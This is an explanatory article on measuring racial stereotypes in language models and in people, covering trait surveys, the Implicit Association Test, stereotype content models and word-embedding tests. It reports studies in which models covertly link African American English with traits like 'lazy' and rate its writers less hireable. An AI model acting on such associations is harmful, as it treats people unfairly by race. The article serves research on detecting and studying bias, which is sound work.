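# Racial stereotypes in language models: how they are measured, compared with human stereotypes, and judged for fairness

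## What it means for a language model to reflect a racial stereotype

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the preceding words. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and some organisations also use language models to label documents or screen job applicants. The models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains stereotypes. Since about 2016, researchers have measured how strongly models associate particular traits with racial groups by adapting the surveys and timed tests that psychologists give to people. Some have then compared the models' results with human results.

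People often summarize this research by saying that language models "reflect" or "mirror" human stereotypes. This can mean several different things, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

Social psychologists divide bias against groups into stereotypes (thinking), prejudice (emotion) and discrimination (behaviour), as in Noba's introductory teaching module *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*.

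Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination can each occur without the other two. In surveys of 1933 and 1951, American students put "lazy" among their top five traits for African Americans. A manager hiring for a warehouse may think of that word when a Black applicant walks in, yet feel no dislike and hire on merit. This is a stereotype without prejudice or discrimination. Another manager may feel hostile towards Black applicants but be unable to name any trait that would explain it, which is prejudice without a stereotype; an earlier edition of *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* uses the same combination to show that the three don't always occur together. A manager with neither the association nor the hostility may still discriminate by turning Black applicants away because the owner has ordered it.

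Definitions of "stereotype" differ on whether it requires belief. Noba's module describes it as a mistaken belief that a category accurately describes a person. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) defines it more widely, as a characteristic associated with a social category, whether through explicit belief or implicit association. The wider definition suits language models better because researchers can apply it without deciding whether a model believes anything. Under this definition, a person or model can reflect a stereotype without endorsing it. Stereotypes of African Americans, for example, include flattering traits such as "musical" as well as unflattering ones such as "lazy".

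### How text becomes probability

For any stretch of text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, written P(w | context). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the words "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and calculates again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of .77. (Strictly, models handle tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

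The probabilities come from pretraining. The model receives billions of words of text, most of it from the web, and predicts each word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the correct word becomes more likely in that context. Nobody writes rules about social groups into the model, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns.

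Racial associations can arise in the same way. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reviews text studies in which African American names appear with negative words more often than European American names do, and a system that learns which words go together will pick up that pattern. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account of people, in which implicit bias comes from absorbing regularities in their surroundings and need not reflect deep personal prejudice. On that account, models should resemble people somewhat because both learn from the same culture.

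Pretraining does not sort text by its purpose. A racist post calling Black people lazy, a historian's quotation of the post and an essay attacking it all use "Black" and "lazy" together. A large model can learn to tell these contexts apart, but each still affects what it learns about those words.

Researchers use an association score to measure how much more strongly a model links a trait to one group than to another. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of .004 after a sentence about a Black worker and .002 after the same sentence about a white worker. The score could be the ratio of these probabilities, which is 2, or the logarithm of that ratio. The model would rarely write "lazy" in either case, so it can have a high association score even if a reader would notice nothing wrong with its output.

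After pretraining, developers train the model further. In an earlier draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this stage "post-training" and the model before it a "base model." In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare candidate answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Developers of recent models also train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference alignment in particular lets developers discourage openly racist answers. It shifts probabilities set in pretraining, and it may shift them in some contexts but not in others.

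### Overt and covert cues

A language model's output depends heavily on how the prompt signals race. An overt cue names the group, with a word such as "Black" or "white", while a covert cue, such as a first name or a dialect, leaves race to be inferred. Researchers have studied one dialect most, African American English (AAE, called AAVE in some studies), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. They usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the prestige variety.

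Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested the same models covertly, through dialect, and overtly, by naming the group. For the covert test they took pairs of texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its Standard American English equivalent with "I am". They put each text in the prompt "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. For the overt test they asked about African Americans by name. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable in the overt test, including "brilliant", and all unfavourable in the covert test, including "lazy".

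Post-training seems to account for part of that gap. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt adjectives was 0.22 for GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which had. The covert adjectives averaged −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Other changes between the two releases may have contributed, but Hofmann and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. The feedback may even bias models against AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score candidate answers during preference alignment, often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

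A covert cue carries information besides race, so a model might be reacting to informality or unusual spelling. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general dislike of dialect nor a dislike of non-standard text could adequately explain their results. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models link the dialect to race. Claude Haiku had to supply names for the writers of 15 matched pairs of sentences. It gave names such as Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone only to the AAE writers, and gave the SAE writers names such as Alex, Casey and Sarah. The sample is small, but a model that responded only to informality would be unlikely to produce this result.

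A model may not process even an overt cue such as "black" as racial, because the word also names a colour. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked a post-trained version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, to pair "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant items. It paired "black" with the unpleasant item in 91.4% of its answers. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the figure dropped to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. They also examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model, and the results suggest that post-training had made it more likely to process the bare words as colours.

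### Four claims in one sentence

One racial stereotype is that African Americans are lazy. Someone who says that a language model is biased on this point could mean that the model can describe the stereotype, that it associates laziness with African Americans, that it presents the stereotype as true, or that the stereotype affects its decisions.

A model knows a stereotype if it can report it correctly; nothing more is required. If a student asks which traits white Americans have historically attached to African Americans, an answer that includes "lazy" is accurate. A model without this knowledge would be less useful to a historian and probably worse at recognising a racist joke. Jurafsky and Martin similarly report that models trained on text with toxic material filtered out were somewhat less toxic but worse at detecting toxicity.

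A model associates laziness with Black people if "lazy" becomes more probable when the text signals a Black speaker, or if the model matches "lazy" with "black" when sorting a list of words. It can do this without writing a sentence about African Americans. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a list of 16 pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each. In the response they single out, GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white". Later models show the tendency too. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which covers ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat among others, found that race had the strongest associations of six categories, with a mean score of 0.61, where zero means no association. However, *A Two-Stage Statistical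 Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in whether they show such associations, and warns against taking neutral-looking output as proof that bias is absent.

Most people who hear that a chatbot is racist imagine it stating a stereotype, such as writing that African Americans are lazy or agreeing when a user says so. Post-training has made this much rarer. Sun and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of the same Llama 3 model, which share their pretraining data, on stereotypes about guilt, weapons and general negativity, not laziness. Agreement with the stereotyped statements fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% after post-training, but the share of word pairings that matched the negative item with "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Whether post-training appears to greatly reduce stereotyping or increase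 it therefore depends on which measure is used.

To act on the stereotype, a model must treat people differently, for instance by rating one applicant lower than another. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports the result closest to the laziness example. Of 19 models, 16 rated the writers of AAE texts as less self-disciplined than the writers of SAE texts, and the gap was statistically significant for nine models. All 19 rated the AAE writers as less hireable, and that gap was statistically significant for 14.

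A model that associates a trait with a racial group does not always act on that association. In the study where Claude Haiku supplied the names, the three models tested chose different adjectives for the two dialects, but when asked how likely each writer was to get into trouble, they answered "unlikely" for nearly every text in both. Bai and colleagues also found weaker bias in decisions than in word pairings. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of the field, call word association a probe of a model's internal "beliefs" and contrast it with the model's "behaviour". The contrast is useful, but "belief" is too strong a word, because an association score shows only that a trait goes with a group in the model's output, and a person who knows a slur but would never use it has the same kind of association.

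### What a comparison with people requires

None of the four claims mentions people. The claim that a model mirrors human stereotypes is a further one, and it requires a measure of the model, a measure of people, and a rule for comparing them.

Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjective probabilities described above with human stereotypes recorded in the Princeton trilogy, surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which students chose traits for ethnic groups from a list, and in a repetition published in 2012. They used an agreement score, which is high when the adjectives that people chose most often rank near the top for the model. To estimate the score expected by chance, they shuffled the adjectives 10,000 times, which gave an average of 0.162. The same models agreed with different surveys depending on the cue in the prompt. Their covert associations agreed best with the 1933 survey, and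 agreement fell with each later survey until it was close to chance for 2012. Their overt associations showed the opposite trend and agreed best with the 2012 survey, though they seldom scored above chance.

The rule for comparing a model with people matters as much as the measures used. Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, including races, genders and occupations, and sorted the answers into kinds of content such as morality, ability and health. They correlated the results with those of a similar study of people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people showed the same pattern across the kinds of content.

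| What the correlation compares | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 (base model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each kind of content comes up | .942 | .958 | .935 |
| Whether the traits sit at the high or low end (honest or dishonest, say) | .555 | .600 | .601 |
| How favourable the traits are | .230 | .267 | .108 |

The models match people almost perfectly on the measure in the top row but barely match them on the one in the bottom row. On average, the traits from ChatGPT and Mixtral were favourable, while those from Llama 3 were close to neutral. That puts Llama 3 closer to the human level, even though it has the lowest correlation in the bottom row.

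Researchers sometimes compare a model with people without a rule for comparing the two measures. Bai and colleagues remark that people also associate "black" with negative words, but less extremely than GPT-4 does. Their human benchmark is the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words, whereas their score for GPT-4 counts which words it paired. Without a way to convert sorting times into counts, their remark is an impression, even if it is likely to be right.

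Most of this evidence concerns American racial categories and the English language. The Princeton surveys questioned American students, AAE is an American dialect, and Nicolas and Caliskan chose categories that matter in the United States. Jurafsky and Martin note that people in the US and other developed countries also wrote a disproportionate share of the training text. Researchers have begun to study other countries and languages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examines people's and models' attitudes to a variety of Dutch shared by young people of several ethnic backgrounds. Most models gave stereotyped ratings, most strongly on social class, but Qwen3-30B's ratings tended to go against the stereotype on five of six attributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the two varieties compared very differently on ethnicity and class,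 but showed no significant difference in how favourably it rated them.

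## How people's stereotypes of racial groups are recorded

The human data that researchers compare with language models comes mainly from trait checklists, free lists in which respondents write their own words, rating scales, and timed sorting tests in which they press keys as fast as they can. Some researchers want respondents' own opinions, while others want their view of what society thinks. The instructions in the oldest and best-known surveys did not make clear which one respondents should give.

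### Trait checklists

Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly published the first survey of the Princeton trilogy in 1933. They gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to select the ones that seemed typical of each of ten ethnic or national groups, including "Negroes", Jews, Turks and Americans. The students then picked the five most typical adjectives for each group. Gustave Gilbert repeated the survey with 333 Princeton students (1951), and Marvin Karlins, Thomas Coffman and Gary Walters did so with 150 (1969). In *Stereotyping by Omission* (2012), Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues used the same adjectives at Princeton again, but replaced "Negroes" with "African Americans". They pooled the answers of 75 students from 2000 and 60 from 2007.

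The simplest result is the percentage of students who chose an adjective as one of their five. The table shows this percentage across the surveys for the five adjectives chosen most often for African Americans in 1933. Years are publication dates; students answered the first three surveys in 1932, 1950 and 1967.

| | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superstitious" | 84% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
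| "lazy" | 75% | 31% | 26% | 11% |
| "happy-go-lucky" | 38% | 17% | 27% | 2% |
| "ignorant" | 38% | 24% | 11% | 9% |
| "musical" | 26% | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Favourability score (−2 to 2) | −0.76 | −0.38 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Adjectives needed to cover half of all choices | 4.6 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 14.4 |

In the 2012 survey, the most common choices were "loud" (36%), "loyal to family ties" (30%), "talkative" (22%), and "very religious" and "musical" (20% each). The students also agreed with one another much less than students did in 1933, when fewer than five adjectives made up half of all choices.

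The favourability score turns the chosen adjectives into one number. Raters first score every adjective from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). In the 2012 study, "ignorant" averaged −1.75 and "brilliant" 1.86. Researchers then take the most popular adjectives for a group, enough to cover half of all choices, and average their ratings, weighted by how many students chose each one. The score is f = Σ(aᵢbᵢ) / Σbᵢ, where aᵢ is the rating of adjective i and bᵢ is the number of students who chose it. If "loud" (−0.65) and "loyal to family ties" (1.08) were the only two adjectives, the score would be (−0.65 × 35.6 + 1.08 × 30.4) / 66.0, or about 0.15.

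The score for African Americans rose in every survey, but the 1933 and 1951 figures are less reliable. Gilbert published only each group's most popular adjectives, so the 1951 score rests on fewer than half of the choices. For both years, researchers had to use favourability ratings from 1967, which would not reflect any earlier change in how flattering a word was. A change in who attends Princeton doesn't seem to explain the rise. The early samples were all male and mostly white, but Bergsieker and colleagues found the same pattern among the 42 white men in their own sample.

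None of the surveys included white Americans as a group, so they don't measure stereotypes of Black people relative to white people and can't be used to calculate a Black–white association score. The nearest comparison is with "Americans", whose favourability score fell from 0.99 to −0.26. In the 2012 survey, more students chose "lazy" for Americans (14%) than for African Americans (11%), and more also chose "ignorant" for Americans (24% against 9%).

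Bergsieker and colleagues doubt that all of the rise in favourability reflects a real change of mind. They think students stopped mentioning the negative parts of stereotypes and kept the neutral or positive parts. To test this, they sorted the adjectives by whether they concerned warmth (a group's intentions towards others) or competence (its ability to carry them out), and scored the two separately. The competence score for African Americans was −1.27 in 1933, −1.23 in 1951, −1.12 in 1969 and 0.00 in 2012. It rose from very negative to neutral but did not become positive, as their account predicts.

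The competence score for African Americans is zero because none of the adjectives it counts concerned competence. It counts only a group's top five adjectives and any others that at least 20% of students chose. Among the adjectives it leaves out, students still chose "lazy" and "ignorant" more often than "intelligent", which 5% chose. The warmth score fits the account less well. It stayed at about 0.45 through the first three surveys and then fell to zero, although on that account the positive parts of a stereotype should have survived.

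### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

Patricia Devine and Andrew Elliot made a more basic objection in 1995. A student asked to choose adjectives that "seem typical" of African Americans could reasonably give either a personal opinion or a widely known stereotype. The trilogy also had no measure of students' prejudice, and by the 1990s its list of adjectives was out of date.

The objection builds on Devine (1989), who argued that stereotypes and personal beliefs are separate parts of what someone knows about a group and may only partly overlap. Devine and Elliot therefore had students go through an updated list twice, once for the cultural stereotype and once for their own beliefs. Students high and low in prejudice knew the same negative stereotype but differed sharply in how far they endorsed it. Devine and Elliot concluded that the trilogy had mostly recorded personal beliefs and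 that the stereotype had not faded.

Whether a study finds a racial stereotype can depend on whether it asks people about existing stereotypes or their own beliefs. In *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"*, a study of eyewitnesses, 67 participants judged whether a Black or a white man was more likely to commit a crime with a weapon, on a scale from 0 (the white man) to 10 (the Black man), with 5 meaning neither. Their average answer was 7.42 when they were asked about existing stereotypes, but 4.79, not significantly different from the midpoint, when they were asked about their own beliefs.

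*Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes* (Ash, Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured knowledge of the stereotype and belief in it separately, as Devine and Elliot had recommended. It found that the stereotype's content had changed since earlier studies but was "if anything, more negative". This conflicts with the improvement in the 2012 survey's favourability score, though the difference in the questions may partly explain the conflict. The conflict matters for language models because Hofmann and colleagues used the trilogy to date the stereotypes that models reproduce. If the trilogy surveys recorded what students were willing to say they believed, a model that matches the 1933 results better than the 2012 results may be reproducing a stereotype that people in 2012 still knew well.

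### Free lists

People answering a checklist can choose only the words on it. The 1933 list of 84 adjectives given to Princeton students did not include "criminal", "uneducated", "athletic" or "poor", so the students could not choose those words, however common those associations were.

Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau (2013) asked 627 American undergraduates to list, in their own words, ten characteristics from the cultural stereotype of a group. Each student was assigned one of 17 groups: five ethnic groups, men, women, or one of the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Black women. The characteristics they listed for Black people included lazy, criminal and uneducated. Of the 15 most frequent characteristics for Black people in general, 12 were also in the top 15 for Black men, but only five for Black women.

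The other groups showed a similar pattern. W. W. Norton's *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, a textbook chapter, notes that students described Middle Eastern women as quiet, as family-oriented and as housewives, but used none of these descriptions for Middle Eastern people in general. When people are asked about an ethnic group with no gender specified, they seem to think mostly of men. A survey of stereotypes about "African Americans" is therefore a questionable benchmark for how a model treats a Black woman's name.

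Researchers score free lists by counting how many respondents mentioned each characteristic. They must first decide which answers mean the same thing, such as whether to count "uneducated" and "ignorant" together, and these decisions can change a trait's rank. Frequency also depends on how readily a word comes to mind. A respondent may know that a trait belongs to the stereotype but not think of it within ten answers. Ghavami and Peplau asked for cultural stereotypes, so their results provide little evidence of what the students themselves believed.

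### Rating scales

Researchers using a rating scale choose the traits, and respondents say how strongly each applies. A common format comes from the semantic differential, which Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum set out in 1957. Respondents place a concept at one of seven points between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. Osgood and colleagues found that answers on many such scales varied mainly along three dimensions, called evaluation, potency and activity.

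The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has used the same kind of scale for racial groups since 1990, with ends such as "hard-working" and "lazy". Respondents also rate white people, so researchers can subtract one rating from the other and get the Black–white comparison that the trilogy lacks. *Stereotyping across intersections of race and age* sets white respondents' answers beside those of white adults who work or volunteer with children:

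| Share rating Black adults as | General Social Survey, 1990 | General Social Survey, 2010 | Adults working with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Hard-working | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| Unintelligent | 29% | 13% | 19% |
| Violence-prone | 51% | not given | 52% |

The adults in the last column are a different population, so their figures aren't a direct continuation of the trend, but the stereotype of laziness was clearly weaker among them than in the 1990 survey, while the stereotype of violence was about as common. A single favourability score can hide such differences between traits.

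Rating scales limit respondents as much as checklists do. The 1990 survey covered six characteristics and left out others, including honesty, for lack of time. Its designers chose the six partly for their importance across many groups, so they left out traits that people associate mostly with one group, such as athletic ability with Black people.

#### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have also tried to find a few dimensions that describe stereotypes of any group. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) presents the best-known attempt, the stereotype content model, which places groups by warmth and competence. Respondents rate how friendly or sincere a group is, and how capable or intelligent. Researchers usually ask how society sees the group, to discourage respondents from giving their own opinions.

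Fiske and colleagues predicted that many groups would score high on one dimension and low on the other. They called the stereotype of a warm but incompetent group paternalistic, and that of a competent but cold group envious. Each of the four combinations goes with an emotion:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity | Admiration |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt | Envy |

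The model also includes a theory of where stereotypes come from, in which people see a group as competent if it has high status and as cold if they think it competes with them. On this view, a stereotype depends on the group's position in society and could change if that position did.

Bergsieker and colleagues used these scales to check their checklist results. They had 165 students rate the ten Princeton groups by name for warmth and competence. Another 258 students rated the groups from the adjectives that earlier students had chosen, without knowing which group the adjectives described. Across the nine groups other than Americans, the two sets of ratings correlated at .95 for warmth and .94 for competence. African Americans, Italians and Irish people were rated high in warmth and neutral in competence. This is good evidence that the two methods order groups in nearly the same way. It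 doesn't show whether students were holding back negative opinions, since they could have done so with both methods.

Describing stereotypes on only two dimensions also loses a lot of detail. "Lazy" and "ignorant" both count as low competence, but an employer might respond to them differently. "Musical" and "very religious", two of the most common choices for African Americans in the 2012 survey, fit neither dimension.

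#### Agency, beliefs and communion

Alex Koch and colleagues (2016) questioned whether warmth and competence were the right dimensions, because earlier researchers had picked them in advance. They asked people to name the groups that make up society, and had others arrange those groups on a screen, with similar ones close together. They then used a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to find the dimensions that best explained the distances.

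Two dimensions stood out in these arrangements. They were agency, which runs from poor and powerless groups to wealthy and powerful ones, and beliefs, which run from conservative to progressive. Communion, which is close to warmth, was not an independent dimension. People tended to see groups near the middle of both agency and beliefs as the most trustworthy and friendly. Koch and colleagues called this the agency-beliefs-communion, or ABC, model.

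The method suits studies of how people divide up a whole society, including groups such as bankers, hippies and Christians. It suits a narrow comparison between two racial groups less well, because the groups can be close together on all three dimensions even though people associate only one of them with crime. The choice between the two stereotype models also limits which similarities a study can find between people and a language model. A study that measures only warmth and competence cannot detect a stereotype about political or religious beliefs.

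### The Implicit Association Test

Respondents to all of these surveys can see what the researcher is asking and adjust their answers. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to avoid this problem. In the usual race version, a person presses one of two keys to sort faces as Black or white and words as good or bad.

| Blocks | Left key | Right key |
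|---|---|---|
| 1 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 5 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. The score comes from blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7, in which each key is used for two categories. A person who associates Black people with bad things more strongly than they do white people should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, and answer faster in them. Half of the participants usually take the pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to do better on whichever pairing comes first.

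The standard score, called D, dates from a 2003 paper by Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji. Researchers discard answers that took more than ten seconds, and leave out anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 0.3 seconds. For each remaining person, they subtract the average time for one pairing from the average time for the other, then divide the difference by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all that person's times across both pairings. They do this separately for the shorter and longer blocks and average the two results. Someone who averages 0.85 seconds with one pairing and 0.75 with the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, gets a D of 0.4. Zero means no difference in speed, and scores can range from −2 to 2.

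D is a relative score, so it cannot separate dislike of Black people from liking for white people. The usual race test uses good and bad words rather than traits like "lazy", so in social psychology's terms it measures something closer to prejudice than to stereotypes. Researchers can replace the good and bad words with trait words, but the two versions may give different results. When David Amodio and Patricia Devine (2006) gave white students a good–bad test and a test of stereotypes about intelligence and athletic ability, the two scores were essentially unrelated.

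Eric Uhlmann, Victoria Brescoll and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2006) suggested that some people may link a group with negative words because they think of it as badly treated rather than as bad. *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations* examines this possibility using race IATs and two questionnaires. The Blatant Prejudice Scale covers open hostility, with items such as whether the respondent would mind having a Black boss. The Symbolic Racism Scale covers resentment and the denial that discrimination still exists. A person with a high D on the IAT but low scores on both questionnaires may have a different reason for that D than someone who scores high on all three.

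#### Reliability and the dispute over behaviour

A test that measures a stable trait should give a person similar scores on different days. Greenwald and Calvin Lai (2020) reviewed studies in which people took an IAT twice and found an average correlation of .50 between the two scores. That is low for a test of individuals, and many people who show a strong association on one day will show a weaker one, or none, on another. Averages over large groups are much steadier because individual fluctuations cancel out.

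Psychologists disagree more about whether the test predicts behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) statistically combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. In studies of Black and white Americans, IAT scores had an average correlation of .24 with measures of behaviour or judgement, compared with .12 for questionnaires about racial attitudes. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the evidence on race and ethnicity with different rules for including results. They found a correlation of about .15, and the IAT predicted behaviour or judgement no better than the questionnaires.

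A correlation of .24 means that differences in IAT scores account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour, and one of .15 means about 2%. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that even effects of this size matter when they apply to many people, or to the same person many times. A 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, found an average correlation of about .10, below both earlier figures, though it was higher in studies whose behaviour measure closely matched the test. In the same year, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 experiments that tried to change implicit measures and found no sign that changing them led to changes in behaviour.

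The Implicit Association Test (IAT) has some value for measuring associations across a population but is of very little use for predicting what one person will do. Bai and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-4's word pairings and its decisions.

### Samples, self-presentation and averages

The Princeton trilogy recorded the views of men at one elite university, almost none of them Black. By the 2012 survey, about a third of the students were not white, but all were still at Princeton. The General Social Survey draws on adults from the whole country, but the figures above are for white respondents only. Much of the largest body of IAT data comes from people who chose to take the test on a website. None of these groups is the population that wrote the text language models learn from.

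The opinions respondents are willing to express have also changed. Bergsieker and colleagues cite work by Katz and Braly, who reported that students in the 1930s gave more favourable opinions of other groups in private than in public. Social pressure at the time favoured expressing prejudice, and some of the hostility in the 1933 survey may have been for show. Today, social pressure discourages expressing prejudice. In one study of many target groups, the prejudice people reported correlated at .96 with how acceptable they thought that prejudice was.

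Bergsieker and colleagues tested how an audience changes people's descriptions of an imaginary student called Pat, who in one version makes intelligent comments but treats people unkindly. Participants described Pat in private notes, to a friend or to casual acquaintances. The less private the audience, the more they left out Pat's unkindness, and their concern about how they would look explained much of the change. Pat's race was unspecified, so the experiment shows that people leave out criticism, but not how much they do so when they describe racial groups. The researchers chose not to vary the audience in their study of ethnic stereotypes, partly because some people don't want to seem racist even to themselves, a motive that an anonymous questionnaire would not remove.

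A survey result describes respondents as a group and may fit few of them individually. In the 2012 survey, for example, only 11% of students included "lazy" among their five adjectives for African Americans. An average rating slightly on the "lazy" side of a scale could come from nearly everyone leaning that way a little, or from a minority with strong views and a majority with none. Ash and colleagues found that the traits chosen by participants with egalitarian values varied more from person to person, so a single list of top traits describes them less well than it would describe a group in close agreement.

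## Measuring stereotypes in written text with word vectors

Since about 2016, researchers have measured racial associations in written text with word vectors, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents one word. A program calculates the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears. Researchers can use this method to study the writing of people they cannot survey, such as those who wrote the books of 1910 and most of those who wrote the web pages that language models learn from.

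Word vectors are much simpler than the models behind chat assistants. They cannot answer questions, and they receive no post-training to discourage offensive answers. An association score from word vectors is therefore best treated as a measure of the human-written text they were trained on, although the algorithm and the researchers' word lists also affect the score.

### How a program learns word vectors

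Word vectors apply the linguist J. R. Firth's 1957 idea that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The best-known algorithm, word2vec, goes through a text with a moving window of a few words. One version predicts the middle word from the words around it, and another predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the correct answer more likely. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of "nurse", whose vector moves a little towards those of feminine words each time it shares a context with "she" or "her". GloVe, another common algorithm, starts from counts of how often words appear near one another across the whole text.

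Two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" both occur near "work" and "job", which is enough to make their vectors similar. In the same way, a name's vector could be similar to that of "lazy" even if nobody had ever called a person with that name lazy, because the name and "lazy" occur near the same words.

Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

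cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), the top line is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the bottom line is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. High similarity means that two words occur in similar contexts, not that they have similar meanings, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can score high.

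Each word in these systems has only one vector, however many meanings it has. The colour "black" and the racial group "Black" share a vector unless the program distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. The vector also combines every use of a word, so it cannot separate racist claims from quotations or criticism of them, as a large language model can.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to word vectors, with cosine similarity in place of sorting speed. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists of words. In the racial version, two lists contain European American names (X) and African American names (Y), and two contain pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). Each name w gets an association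 difference:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over the words in A − mean of cos(w, b) over the words in B

A positive result means that the name is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose the association differences are 0.10 for Emily, 0.06 for Greg, −0.02 for Lakisha and −0.06 for Jamal. The mean is 0.08 for Emily and Greg and −0.04 for Lakisha and Jamal, a difference of 0.12. The sample standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.073, so the effect size is 0.12 / 0.073, or about 1.64.

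The effect size doesn't show how large the association differences are, or whether a group's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. If all four differences were ten times smaller, it would still be 1.64, because the spread would shrink along with the gap. It would also stay the same if every name scored 0.10 higher, even though all four names would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. A high score therefore shows that African American names are less close to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than European American names are, but not that they are close to unpleasant words. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, make the same point by splitting the test into separate parts for each group and each word list. A large total can come from one strong association, the absence of another, or both.

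A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the names, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions that give a bigger gap than the real one. The four names above can be divided in only six ways. The real division gives the biggest gap, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so four names could never provide convincing evidence. With 32 names in each group, there are more than a billion billion divisions, so very small p-values are possible.

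Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors from 840 billion words and symbols of web text. They ran three tests on racially distinctive names:

| Source of the names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Names per group | Effect size | p-value below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first IAT study | 25 of each, from the same study | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| A hiring experiment | 25 of each, from the first IAT study | 16 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
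| The same hiring experiment | 8 of each, from a later IAT study | 16 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |

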